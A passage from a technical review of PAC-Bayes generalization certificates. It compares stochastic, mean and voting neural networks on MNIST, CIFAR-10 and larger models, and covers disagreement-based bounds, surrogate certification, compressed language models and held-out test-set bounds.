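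The mean of a learnt prior is already a good network, so the posterior can stay close to it. A small σ then adds little to the divergence between posterior and prior, and networks drawn with little noise behave much like the mean network. For the fully connected network with f_quad, the divergence per training example was 0.1383 with the random prior and 0.0010 with the learnt one.

If this explanation is right, a weaker penalty on the divergence should shrink the gap, because training can then move the mean further and reduce the noise. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues ran such an experiment for a different purpose, to show how a weaker penalty affects the certificate. They retrained the convolutional MNIST network after cutting the weight of the divergence in every objective to a thousandth or less. Together with the original runs, this gives eight posteriors with a random Gaussian prior, listed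 here by divergence:

| Objective | KL/n | Certificate (%) | Stochastic (%) | Mean (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f_classic | 0.062 | 22.77 | 8.69 | 4.25 | 4.44 |
| f_quad | 0.104 | 21.65 | 5.13 | 2.57 | 2.56 |
| f_lambda | 0.126 | 22.02 | 3.97 | 2.07 | 1.90 |
| f_classic, weak penalty | 0.217 | 28.46 | 3.43 | 2.08 | 1.35 |
| f_quad, weak penalty | 0.217 | 28.24 | 3.05 | 1.93 | 1.12 |
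| f_lambda, weak penalty | 0.300 | 32.41 | 2.22 | 1.44 | 0.78 |
| f_bbb | 0.395 | 36.45 | 1.54 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| f_bbb, weak penalty | 0.640 | 49.74 | 1.07 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

As the divergence rises, the gap falls at every step, but the certificate mostly gets worse, going from about 22% to almost 50%. So with a random prior, one can have a fairly low certificate or a stochastic network that behaves like its mean, but not both. A learnt prior largely removes this conflict.

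These results do not isolate the effect of noise, because the divergence also grows when the mean moves, and the tables do not separate the two contributions. A better test would keep one posterior's mean fixed and measure the stochastic error at several noise levels. One convolutional MNIST network, in which every weight started with a standard deviation of 0.05, provides some direct information about the noise. Training reduced the noise most in the input and output layers, presumably because errors there do more damage.

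With learnt priors, the gap no longer follows the order of the divergences. On the fully connected network, the gap is 0.41 points at a divergence per example of 0.0001, 0.16 at 0.0010, 0.11 at 0.0054 and 0.26 at 0.0704. Differences this small may be due to chance. On CIFAR-10, the quality of the prior seems to matter more than the objective. The average gap is 0.31 points when the prior was learnt from 50% of the training data and 0.04 points when it was learnt from 70%. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest that training on CIFAR-10 finds a large region of weights that are about equally good, so noise within it does little harm.

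An older result does not fit this account. In 2019, Rivasplata and colleagues reported an error of 1.4% on MNIST and a certificate of 2.3% for a stochastic network with a random prior. The later tables give 9.21% and 31.55% for a similar network, also with a random prior. The earlier network had one more hidden layer and trained for a million steps, but neither difference obviously explains a certificate 14 times lower. The later figures seem more reliable, since Dziugaite and Roy also obtained high certificates with random priors, between 16% and 22%, even on the easier two-class task. The 2019 experiments tested only sampled weights, so they don't show how the random network's error differs from that of the mean or voting network.

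Dziugaite and Roy's experiments come close to comparing a stochastic network with the network at its posterior's mean. The experiments started from networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, which had test errors of 1.3% to 1.8%. The stochastic networks built around them had errors of 3.2% to 3.5%, which were 1.6 to 2.0 points higher. The stochastic figures are upper limits that overstate the measured error by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and the trained network is close to the posterior's mean but not identical to it. With those reservations, the result agrees with the pattern for random priors.

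### What 10,000 test images can resolve

The significance of a gap of 0.16 or −0.21 points depends on the standard errors of the measured error rates. If a network's true error rate is p, its measured error rate on n test images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With 10,000 images, this is 0.10 points at an error rate of 1%, 0.14 points at 2%, and 0.36 points at 15%. If two networks were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference between their error rates would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

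By this standard, the large gaps on MNIST are very unlikely to be due to chance. With a random prior, the gap is 3.63 points for the fully connected network, about ten standard errors, and 2.56 points for the convolutional one, about nine. The running example's gap of 0.16 points is less than one standard error, and the largest gap for a learnt prior on MNIST, 0.41 points, is almost exactly two. On CIFAR-10, the standard error of a gap is between 0.5 and 0.6 points, so the largest gap, 1.00 points, is only 1.6 standard errors, and the seven negative gaps are all well under one standard error in size.

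This calculation is too pessimistic, because all three predictors were tested on the same images. The gap between two predictors' error rates depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. If these make up a share d of the n test images and the gap is g, the standard error of the gap is √((d − g²)/n), or roughly √(d/n).

Suppose that on 50 images in the running example, one of the stochastic and mean networks is wrong and the other is right. Since the stochastic network makes 16 more errors, it alone is wrong on 33 of these images and the mean network alone on 17. The standard error of the gap is 0.07 percentage points, so the gap of 0.16 points is more than two standard errors. If there are 100 such images, the split is 58 to 42, the standard error is 0.10 points, and the evidence is weak again.

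On CIFAR-10, a share of 5% would give a standard error of 0.22 points. The gap of 1.00 points would then be clearly distinguishable from zero, but the gap of −0.21 points would not. The published tables contain only error rates, so readers cannot calculate the actual standard error from them. Recording both predictions for each image would take no extra computation, and anyone who plans to deploy the mean network should do it.

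Drawing several weight vectors per image would also make the stochastic network's measured error slightly less noisy. The error varies by chance with both the weights drawn and the images tested, and averaging over ten draws per image removes most of the variation from the weights.

Counting the signs of the gaps across rows is also inconclusive for CIFAR-10. If the mean and stochastic networks were equally good, each nonzero gap would be negative with probability one half, and seven or fewer of the 23 would be negative about 5% of the time. That is suggestive at best, and the true evidence is weaker because the rows share test images and groups of four share a prior, so they are not independent.

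The sign of the gap on CIFAR-10 therefore remains uncertain, although the gap is small. The curvature argument for a lower loss at the mean does not settle the sign. *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2023) uses the same expansion to recommend the fixed network for prediction, but presents it only as an intuition. Negative gaps this small could be exceptions to the argument or noise.

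### The vote

The factor-two bound allows the vote's error to be up to twice the Gibbs risk, but the vote's error did not exceed the stochastic network's by more than 0.05 points in any of the 56 rows. On CIFAR-10, the vote's error was lower in 21 of 24 rows, and the average over all 24 was 0.43 points lower.

On CIFAR-10, the vote has a lower error than the mean network in 22 of 24 rows, and its error is 0.26 points lower on average. On MNIST with random Gaussian priors under the full penalty, the mean network has the lower error in seven of eight rows, though never by more than 0.2 points. The two perform about equally well on these tasks, but it would be a mistake to treat the mean network as a low-compute approximation to the vote in general.

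Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also trained ordinary networks without aiming for a certificate, setting aside 4% or 5% of the training data to choose the settings. On MNIST, these had errors of 1.52% (fully connected) and 0.92% (convolutional), against 1.86% and 1.05% for the mean networks trained with f_quad and learnt priors. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers had errors of 19.46%, 15.66% and 14.13%, against 21.37%, 15.53% and 14.69% for the corresponding mean networks with the better prior. Training for a certificate thus often reduces accuracy somewhat even if one deploys the mean network, and a small gap between the errors of the random and mean networks does not rule out this reduction.

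### Choosing a network by its certificate

A certificate can be useful even if it is not a guarantee for the deployed network. If random networks with lower certificates also tend to have mean networks with lower error, an engineer could use the certificate to choose among training settings without setting aside data for validation.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tested this with more than 600 runs of the convolutional network on MNIST, all with f_quad and a learnt prior. They varied six settings: the noise of the prior, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for both the prior and the posterior. Dropout randomly switches off units while the prior is being trained. To get a wide range of results, they used only 10% of the training images, but they kept the full test set.

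Higher certificates clearly went with higher test errors for the stochastic network. For the mean network the trend was still roughly linear, but the points scattered more. Errors varied most among runs with high certificates and were fairly consistent among runs with low ones, so the certificate is more reliable for picking one of the better settings than for ranking the worse ones. In a separate experiment that kept the settings fixed and varied the number and width of the layers in a fully connected network, lower certificates also went with lower stochastic test errors.

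The looser relation for the mean network is expected if noise drives the gap. Two runs can have equally good means but different amounts of noise. The noisier run has more errors in its stochastic network and so tends to get a higher certificate, even though its mean network would perform just as well when deployed. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) repeated the 600-run experiment in a follow-up study, *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, and their results support this reading. They found that the noise of the prior and the use of dropout both had a big effect on the certificate, independently of the test error of the network at the prior's centre. The divergence term also strongly influenced the certificate, and some priors with mediocre centres still led to good certificates.

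Across training objectives, the certificate is a poor guide to the mean network's test error. The CIFAR-10 results cover six combinations of network and prior, each with four objectives. In all six, f_classic has the lowest certificate and f_bbb the highest. But f_bbb gives the mean network with the lowest test error in all six, and f_classic gives the one with the highest in five. Choosing the objective with the lowest certificate would have led to a mean network with a test error 0.75 to 2.8 points above the lowest of the four.

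The reversal arises because f_bbb allows a much larger divergence, which lowers the error but inflates the certificate. It has little to do with replacing a random network by a fixed one, since the random networks show it too. The 600 runs all used f_quad as the objective, and the certificate proved useful in that setting.

### Other data sets and larger networks

The follow-up study also measured the gap on five tabular data sets and MNIST, using fully connected networks with 100 units per layer and learnt priors. Each data set has two posteriors, one trained with a small validation set for choosing the prior and one trained without it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues averaged the stochastic error over ten draws per example. The mean network's error was lower than this average in nine of the twelve cases and equal, to the precision given, in the other three.

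The largest gap in that study was 1.1 points, on the Electricity data set, where the stochastic network's error was 21.4% and the mean network's was 20.3%. Several of the test sets are small. Bioresponse, for example, has about 750 test examples, so an error rate near 26% has a standard error of 1.6 points, and its gaps of 0.5 and 0.7 points are weak evidence on their own. But the consistent sign of the gaps is some evidence that the mean network is usually no worse than the stochastic one. All twelve mean networks again had test errors at or below the stochastic network's certificate.

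Measurements on larger networks come from Bayesian deep learning, where the aim is to obtain realistic estimates of uncertainty. They have no PAC-Bayes certificates, but they do compare the mean of a Gaussian posterior with averages over its draws. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, used IVON, a training method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight at about the cost of ordinary training. They averaged the networks' output probabilities instead of counting votes. Converted from accuracy to error, in percent, their results for image classification are:

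| Network and data | Mean network | Average of 2 draws | Average of 4 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 22.8 | 23.6 | 23.1 |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 12.5 |
| Very small ViT, CIFAR-10 | 20.1 | 21.7 | 20.7 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 50 layers, and ViT stands for vision transformer. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-100 has 100. The standard errors over five or ten training runs are at most 0.1 points, so most of these differences are real. On a fourth task, answering questions about pictures with the BEiT-3 model, the mean network scored 73.8% and the average of two draws scored 73.3%.

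The table has no column for a single draw, which is what the stochastic network uses, but one can estimate the error. Averaging M draws divides the variance by M, so the extra error from sampling should shrink roughly in proportion to 1/M. Fitting this rule to the figures for two and four draws gives single-draw errors of about 24.6%, 14.0% and 23.7%. The mean network's error would then be lower by about 1.8, 1.2 and 3.6 points.

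The same rule predicts errors of 22.6%, 12.0% and 19.7% for an average over infinitely many draws. As a partial check, Wieczorek and colleagues' method approximates the full average analytically in one pass, by carrying means and variances through each layer, and its errors are 22.5%, 11.9% and 19.7%. The agreement is encouraging, but both sets of figures are approximations, and rounding in the table alone could shift the single-draw estimates by several tenths of a point.

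If these estimates are about right, large networks with this kind of posterior behave more like the MNIST networks with random priors than like those with learnt priors, in that a single draw does worst and the mean network does better. The full average appears to do better still, by 0.2 to 0.9 points. Averaging only a few draws, such as two or four, can be worse than using the mean network, as the ResNet-50 figures show.

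Averaging more draws does not always help. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, studied TabICLv2, a model that labels the rows of a new table using some labelled rows as context. They trained it with IVON and compared averages of 8 and 64 draws with the mean network, using paired tests over 30 data sets. They measured the probability that the model gave to the right labels, which is more sensitive than the error rate. They conclude that this kind of averaging adds little, while averaging networks from separate training runs consistently improves predictions. Draws from a single Gaussian are probably too similar for their errors to cancel out.

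### Where measurements are lacking

The results with certificates cover only networks of up to about 13 million weights and pictures in ten classes. The larger networks have posteriors trained for other purposes, with noise that was not chosen to make a certificate tight. So it is unclear whether a large network with a learnt prior and a useful certificate would have a gap near zero, as on CIFAR-10, or a gap of one or more points, as the IVON figures suggest. Testing this would not be difficult, since it requires only the mean network's error and the single-draw error for a posterior that already has a certificate.

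Overall error rates can also hide a serious difference on a rare class. MNIST and CIFAR-10 have roughly equal numbers of images in each class, so results on them don't show whether this happens. If 1% of inputs belong to an important class, such as a rare disease, and the mean network misses 20 percentage points more of them than the stochastic network does, a test set of 10,000 would contain 20 extra errors among 100 images. The overall gap would change by only 0.2 percentage points, which is as large as the worst negative gap on CIFAR-10, and that gap could not be distinguished from zero on the test set. Anyone relying on the mean network for such a class would need a separate and much larger sample of it.

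The image experiments test on data from the same source as their training data, so they do not show what happens when inputs change. Weight noise may barely affect a network's outputs on familiar images but change them greatly on unfamiliar ones, and the gap could then grow in either direction. The TabICLv2 study is the closest to a test of this, because its networks learn from synthetic tables and then label real ones. Hülskamp and colleagues expect networks from separate training runs to disagree more as real tables differ more from the synthetic ones, since nothing in training constrains their answers on such tables. It is not known whether the draws from a single posterior and its mean would also disagree more. A certificate would not help answer this, because it applies only to inputs from the original source.

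## Certifying the fixed network by how often it disagrees with the certified one

The mean network can be much worse than the stochastic network only if the two often give different labels. Anyone who has both networks can use unlabelled data to measure how often they disagree.

### From the certificate to the fixed network

Suppose the fixed network h gets an input wrong. A network drawn from the posterior Q either gets that input wrong too, or gives the right label and so disagrees with h. Averaging over inputs and weight draws gives

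L(h) ≤ L(Q) + D,

where D, the disagreement rate, is the probability that h and a fresh draw from Q give different labels to a new input. The inequality holds for any two predictors, whatever their architecture and training. In the single-weight example, the mean network is always wrong and disagrees with 99.2% of the draws, so the bound is 0.8% + 99.2% = 100%, which is correct.

To estimate D, one takes m unlabelled inputs that played no part in training. For each input, one draws a new weight vector from Q, runs both networks and notes whether their labels differ. The comparisons are independent and each has probability D of showing a difference, so the number of disagreements, k, follows a binomial distribution. The upper limit on D is the largest p for which k or fewer disagreements would still have probability at least δ:

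Bin(k, m, δ) = max { p : Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ (m choose i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ⁱ ≥ δ }.

New weights have to be drawn for every input. If the same draw were used for all inputs, the count would measure how often that particular network disagrees with h, and that rate could be unusually low.

Kääriäinen (2005), in *Generalization Error Bounds Using Unlabeled Data*, turned this into a theorem. Let α be a certificate for the random classifier that fails with probability at most δ/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the labelled data, the unlabelled data and the random draws,

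L(h) ≤ α + Bin(k, m, δ/2).

Half of the allowed failure probability goes to the certificate and half to the disagreement limit. The equal split is for convenience, and any split with the same total would work because the two failure probabilities add up.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did not publish disagreement counts for the running example, so suppose the stochastic and mean networks give different labels to 80 of 10,000 unlabelled images. The upper limit on D is then about 1.0%, with a 1% chance of failure. Adding the 2.79% certificate gives a limit of about 3.8% on the mean network's risk, about twice its measured test error of 1.86%. The certificate fails with probability at most 3.5%, so the combined limit holds with at least 95.5% confidence.

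More images would not help much. With 800 disagreements among 100,000 images, the limit on D would be 0.87%. But with 8 among 1,000, it would be about 1.7%, which would raise the total to 4.5%.

### When this beats the factor of two

The factor-two bound applies only to the vote and gives 5.58%. The disagreement bound also applies to the vote, and with 10,000 images it is below 5.58% if there are at most about 240 disagreements.

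For the vote, this should nearly always be the case. On any input, the vote's label has at least as large a share of the networks as the right label, so the share that disagree with the vote is no larger than the share that err. Averaged over inputs, the disagreement rate D is therefore at most the Gibbs risk L(Q), and L(Q) + D is at most 2L(Q). The factor of two comes from assuming the worst about D instead of measuring it. In the running example, the stochastic network's test error of 2.02% suggests no more than about 200 disagreements.

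The mean network has no such ceiling on D, so everything depends on the measurement.

The bound can also be loose, because it treats every disagreement as an error of the fixed network. Let A be the probability that only the fixed network is wrong, B the probability that only the random draw is wrong, and C the probability that both are wrong but give different labels. Then D = A + B + C, while L(h) − L(Q) = A − B. The bound therefore overstates the fixed network's risk by 2B + C, even with unlimited data.

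Suppose C is zero in the example above. The mean network makes 16 fewer errors than the stochastic one, so the 80 disagreements are 48 images that only the stochastic network gets wrong and 32 that only the mean network gets wrong. The mean network's error rate is 0.16 percentage points lower, but the bound adds 0.8 points to the certificate. We cannot tell from unlabelled images which network is right, and anyone with labels can count the fixed network's errors directly.

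The bound is loosest for noisy posteriors. With a random prior, the fully connected network had a stochastic error of 9.21% and a mean error of 5.58%, so the random and mean networks must disagree on at least 3.63% of the images. Adding this to the certificate of 31.55% gives a bound of more than 35% on the mean network's error, although that network classifies over 94% of the test images correctly. The random network's extra errors raise the bound.

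### Early results with simpler classifiers

Kääriäinen applied the theorem to a bound based on cross-validation. One divides the labelled data into, say, ten parts and trains ten classifiers, each on nine of the parts. Each classifier's errors on the part left out of its training give a limit on its risk. The random classifier uses one of the ten, chosen at random, for each input, so its certificate is the average of the ten limits. One then trains a classifier on all the labelled data and measures how often it disagrees with the random one. Kääriäinen tested this on MNIST with support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate classes by a wide margin, and concluded that the bound "may be tight enough to be useful in practice".

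In the same year, Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, tested several versions of the method on 29 combinations of data set and learning algorithm. They hid the labels of 10% of each data set to obtain unlabelled examples, allowed a total failure probability of 1%, and averaged over ten runs. These are some of their results for ten-fold cross-validation, in percent:

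| Data and learner | Certificate for random classifier | Bound for final classifier | Measured error of final classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, support vector machine | 2.29 | 3.03 | 1.65 |
| Letter, support vector machine | 3.48 | 4.76 | 2.02 |
| Letter, decision tree | 14.87 | 27.03 | 11.88 |
| Covtype, decision tree | 6.00 | 11.91 | 5.45 |
| Vote, decision tree | 25.49 | 40.59 | 2.27 |

The step to the final classifier adds about one percentage point to the bound for support vector machines but can double it for decision trees, because a small change in the training data can produce a tree that has about the same error rate but labels many inputs differently. A small sample also loosens the limit on D. The Vote data set has only about 44 unlabelled records, so the limit would be about 11% even with no disagreements among them.

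Kääriäinen and Langford also tried a PAC-Bayes certificate for two-class linear classifiers. Their posterior is a Gaussian centred on a multiple of the trained weight vector, so the trained classifier gives the same answers as the posterior mean. This is the same substitution as in the running example, but in a much simpler model. In distinguishing the digit 0 from the other digits, the certificate was 2.52% and the bound for the fixed classifier was 3.43%, compared with a measured error of 0.28%. Results were poor on small data sets, with the bound exceeding 100% on two of them.

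With a linear classifier, the mean and the vote agree, so we can compare the disagreement bound with the factor-two bound on the same tasks. Doubling the certificate for the digit 0 gives 5.04%, which is clearly worse than the disagreement bound. The disagreement bound is also lower on five of the other seven tasks with a PAC-Bayes certificate, and both bounds exceed 100% on the remaining two.

However, none of the PAC-Bayes results was competitive with the alternatives. The best version overall had no randomness. Kääriäinen and Langford trained one classifier on 90% of the labelled data, certified it on the remaining 10%, and measured how often it disagreed with a classifier trained on all of the data. On MNIST this gave an error bound of 2.84%.

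### Certifying an ordinary network through a surrogate

The fixed network can be unrelated to the certified one and need not come from the posterior. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this to certify ordinary networks trained without a certificate in mind. They call the network of interest the target and train a separate surrogate that is easy to certify. Their bound on the target's error rate is the surrogate's certificate plus the binomial limit on the disagreement rate. The underlying inequality is the one Kääriäinen used, though Bazinet and colleagues take it from a 2024 paper on selecting subsets of training data.

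They tried surrogates from three families of theory:

- Sample compression theory covers networks that one can reconstruct from a small part of the training data, and certifies them on the rest. One version simply trains on a random subset. Others choose the subset with care, such as Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm that adds examples to the training set a few at a time.
- Model compression theory covers networks with a short description in bits. The surrogate is a network trained on part of the data, with a small adjustment that takes up about 40 bytes.
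- PAC-Bayes surrogates are stochastic networks with a learnt prior, trained with the code of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

The targets were a convolutional network on MNIST and ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Bazinet and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for validation and 20% of the remainder for measuring disagreement, which on MNIST is 10,800 images. The bounds hold with 99% confidence, and the figures are averages over five runs, in percent:

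| Surrogate | Bound on target, MNIST | Bound on target, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed network | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Best method of choosing a subset | 21.50 | 81.72 |
| Measured error of the target | 0.50 | 5.84 |

For comparison, Bazinet and colleagues computed two bounds that apply to an unmodified network without a surrogate. One, based on the size of the weights, was hundreds of millions of percent on MNIST. The other, which Than and Phan (2025) proposed in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification to the trained models*, was 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, close to the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. Bazinet and colleagues also argue that Than and Phan use the training data to divide up the inputs, which seems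 to break the conditions of their theorem.

By that standard, all the disagreement bounds are strong except a few on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the bounds for the four better surrogates are still three to ten times the target's measured error. On CIFAR-10, the bounds are loose partly because of the surrogates' own errors. The PAC-Bayes surrogate had a test error of 11.33%, almost twice the target's, and a certificate of 14.04%. The disagreement term added another 14 points. Since the target is right on many of the images that the surrogate gets wrong, the bound counts many of the surrogate's errors twice, once in the certificate and once as disagreements.

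The best surrogate was again the simplest, a network trained on part of the data and checked on the rest, as Kääriäinen and Langford had found 21 years earlier. The PAC-Bayes and compressed surrogates also resembled that network. For the PAC-Bayes surrogate, the total divergence between posterior and prior was only 4.7 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, so training had barely moved the posterior from the pretrained network. For the compressed surrogates on CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues note that the adjustment improved the pretrained network only marginally, if at all.

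A random surrogate has two further disadvantages. Its weight noise causes disagreements of its own, and the method Bazinet and colleagues use to estimate the average disagreement adds two allowances that raise the estimate. They draw a set of networks, compare each with the target on the whole disagreement set, and then add one allowance for the limited number of networks and another for the limited number of images. If they used the 2,000 draws they list for MNIST, a measured disagreement of 1% would become 2.0% after the first allowance and 2.5% after the second. They added 2.55 points to the certificate, so the measured rate was probably about 1%.

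Kääriäinen's scheme makes one fresh draw for each image, so it needs only one binomial limit. With 108 disagreements among 10,800 images and the same failure probability per step, that limit would be about 1.3%, and the bound on the target would fall from 4.8% to about 3.6%. On CIFAR-10, the same change would lower the bound by less, because the allowances account for only about 3 of the 14 points.

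The set of unlabelled images need not be large. Bazinet and colleagues varied its size on MNIST from 108 to 10,800 images and found that the bound fluctuated a lot with fewer than 1,000 images and improved only slightly with more. They suggest using at least one to two thousand.

They also extend the method from error rates to losses that depend on the predicted probabilities. If the loss can change by at most K times the change in these probabilities, the disagreement term becomes

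2K · kl⁻¹( D₁/2, ln(1/δ)/m ),

where D₁ is the sum over classes of the absolute differences between the two networks' probabilities, averaged over the m inputs, and kl⁻¹ is the inversion used for the PAC-Bayes certificate. For the cross-entropy loss, K is so large that this bound is useless. Bazinet and colleagues instead compare the two networks' losses on labelled examples, which gives up the main attraction of the method.

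### Training the surrogate to agree

Training the surrogate to imitate the target on the unlabelled data could reduce their disagreement, but it would also bias the disagreement count, because the surrogate is chosen to have few disagreements on those same inputs. Requiring the limit on D to hold for all possible surrogates at once corrects for this, but the correction grows with the length of the surrogate's description. That length then counts twice, because it already appears in the surrogate's certificate.

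Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. After setting aside validation data, they used 85% of the remaining training data without labels, which left about 500,000 labelled reviews. The surrogates were the same models with adjustments of about 2 kilobytes. On a loss with a maximum of 0.18, the bound for DistilBERT was 0.059, against a measured loss of 0.012. The bound for GPT-2 was barely informative at 0.152, against a measured loss of 0.010. The double penalty favoured a short description of the GPT-2 surrogate over accuracy, and the surrogate's test loss was more than three times the target's.

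So far, the tightest bounds come from surrogates that were not trained to agree with the target. Bazinet and colleagues list this as a limitation, since training then does not control how often the two disagree.

### Compressed networks as certified substitutes

A certificate can cover a different network from the deployed one even if neither is random. The divergence for a single network is finite when the set of candidates is finite, and it is small when the network has a short description. If a code describes the network in B bits, a prior can give that network a probability of about 2 to the power −B, which makes the divergence about B ln 2. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each would have a divergence of about 11 million, far too large for a useful bound. Researchers therefore compress the network severely, and the certificate then covers the compressed version.

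Large language models are the main example. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for such models in 2024. They trained small adjustments to the weights inside a random low-dimensional subspace, so very few numbers described the whole change. A second paper by Lotfi and colleagues that year treated single tokens (words or parts of words), rather than whole documents, as the data points. *Compute-Optimal LLMs* reduces each weight to 4 bits with a method called GPTQ. Than and Phan point out that all such bounds are for the quantized or compressed models and may not hold for the originals.

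Newer work has shortened the codes, but some of it still substitutes one model for another. *Requential Coding* (2026) reports bounds that improve as models grow, with the training data held at 2 billion tokens. But its codes describe distilled "student" models, and it compares the bounds with test losses from models trained in the normal way.

The disagreement bound could extend a certificate for the compressed network to the original. Bazinet and colleagues measured this last step for DistilBERT and GPT-2 on the review task. With 4 bits per weight, the upper limit on disagreement with the full network was about 2% for each model's better training method. With 8 bits it could be even lower, while 2 bits did serious damage. The quantized networks were still too large for an informative certificate of their own, so the result limits how much quantization can change the error rate, but not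 how high the rate was originally.

Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, combine the two steps. They group a quantized model with all the other versions that have identical losses on the training sample. The group has a larger prior probability than any single member, so the guarantee for a random member carries a smaller penalty than a guarantee for the model itself. The members may behave differently on new text, so they use fresh inputs, which they call probes, to extend the guarantee to the chosen model. This adds a term to the bound, which is an upper limit on the average absolute difference between the losses of the chosen model and a random member. The argument is the same as Kääriäinen's, but uses losses instead of labels.

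Eamaz and Soltanalian also work out when grouping and then transferring the bound is better than certifying the model directly. Suppose that grouping lowers the bound by one percentage point before the transfer. If the two networks agree on every probe, it takes 459 probes to show with 99% confidence that the transfer adds less than one point. Any differences on the probes raise this number. If the transfer raises the bound by more than grouping lowered it, it is better to certify the model directly.

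Deploying the compressed network also avoids the substitution. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do this for language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. They start from an existing safety model, whose weights stay fixed and add nothing to the bound, and train a tiny adjustment. In one configuration with 32 layers, the adjustment has one 2-bit number per layer. The description would take 576 bits with a separate 16-bit scale for each layer, but sharing one scale across all layers reduces it to 80.

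If the judge erred on 5% of 10,000 labelled examples, Lamb and colleagues' formula would give an upper limit on its error rate of about 13.8% with the longer description and about 8.0% with the shorter one, at 95% confidence. These error and sample figures are illustrative, but the shared scale gave the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, data set and loss that they tested. The limit applies to the quantized judge that is deployed, so there is no disagreement to measure. However, quantization may reduce accuracy, and the method needs a starting model that is already good at the task.

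### Conditions for using the disagreement bound

Both terms of the bound must apply to the inputs that the network will meet in use. If these inputs change, one can easily measure the disagreement rate again on new unlabelled inputs, but the certificate still covers only the old ones. A low disagreement rate does not extend it to the new inputs, because two networks can be wrong in the same way. A sudden rise in disagreement is a useful warning that the inputs have changed, but the absence of a rise is only weak evidence that they have not. The distribution can change for reasons that are easy to overlook. For a safety judge, Lamb and colleagues require that the model being judged keep the same weights, system prompt and method of generating text, and that it receive the same kinds of prompt from users.

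The unlabelled inputs must also be independent of each other and of both networks. A thousand successive frames of one video carry much less information than a thousand separate photographs, so the binomial limit calculated from them would be too low. If an engineer uses the same images to choose among several fixed networks, the limit must account for that choice, but it rises only slightly when the list is short. In the illustrative example, dividing the 1% failure probability among ten candidates raises the limit on D from about 1.0% to 1.1%.

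Measuring the disagreement requires running both networks. A customer who receives only the fixed network and the certificate cannot do this, because running the random network requires the posterior's means and standard deviations. The random network runs only during the check, so it adds no computation once the fixed network is in service. During the check, the fixed network should run exactly as it will when deployed. Eamaz and Soltanalian stress that the numerical precision of intermediate results can change a language model's output even when the stored weights are identical, so a check on a high-precision version does not cover a low-precision one.

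Finally, like any overall error rate, the bound can be low even when the two networks differ seriously on a rare class. Checking that class separately requires labels to identify its members.

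## Certifying the fixed network with held-out labelled data

The disagreement bound needs a second, certified network because its comparison uses no labels. With fresh labelled examples, an engineer can test the deployed network directly and use its error count to certify it. This simple method is the baseline for judging any argument that starts from a stochastic network.

### The test-set bound

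Suppose an engineer fixes the network h before looking at n labelled test examples, and h gets k of them wrong. The binomial limit that served for disagreements now applies to errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(h) ≤ Bin(k, n, δ).

The bound contains no prior or divergence because nobody used the test examples to choose h. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) describe it in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* as tight among test-set bounds when each answer is either right or wrong.

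In the running example, the mean network made 186 errors on 10,000 test images. With 97.5% confidence (δ = 0.025), the mean network's own risk is therefore at most about 2.1%. The certificate for the stochastic network was higher, at 2.79%, with a slightly lower confidence of 96.5%.

The error bound depends on the formula used. The Chernoff test-set bound replaces the exact binomial sum with kl(k/n‖L(h)) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n and gives about 2.25%. Hoeffding's inequality gives 3.2%, which is worse than the PAC-Bayes certificate.

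The test-set bound also applies to the stochastic network, as long as it draws new weights for every image. Its 202 errors give a limit of about 2.3%, so the bound's advantage does not come from fixing the weights. The bound also works for a network trained without a certificate in mind. The ordinary fully connected network that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained for comparison had a test error of 1.52%, which gives a limit of about 1.8%.

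These comparisons somewhat favour the test-set bound, because it uses 10,000 labelled images in addition to the 60,000 used for training. But far fewer would be enough. A network with 24 errors on 1,290 test images, about 2% of the number in the MNIST training set, would also have an error rate of 1.86%, and its limit would be just below 2.79%.

### Comparisons on large and small data sets

In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, the PAC-Bayes bounds were 16% to 22%, while Chernoff bounds from held-out data were about 3%. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) recommends using validation data to get numerically tight guarantees on deep networks in general.

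Small data sets should suit PAC-Bayes better, because holding out examples for testing leaves fewer for training, and a small test set gives only a weak limit on the risk. If 10 of 30 examples are held out and the network gets all 10 right, the upper limit on its risk is still 26% at 95% confidence.

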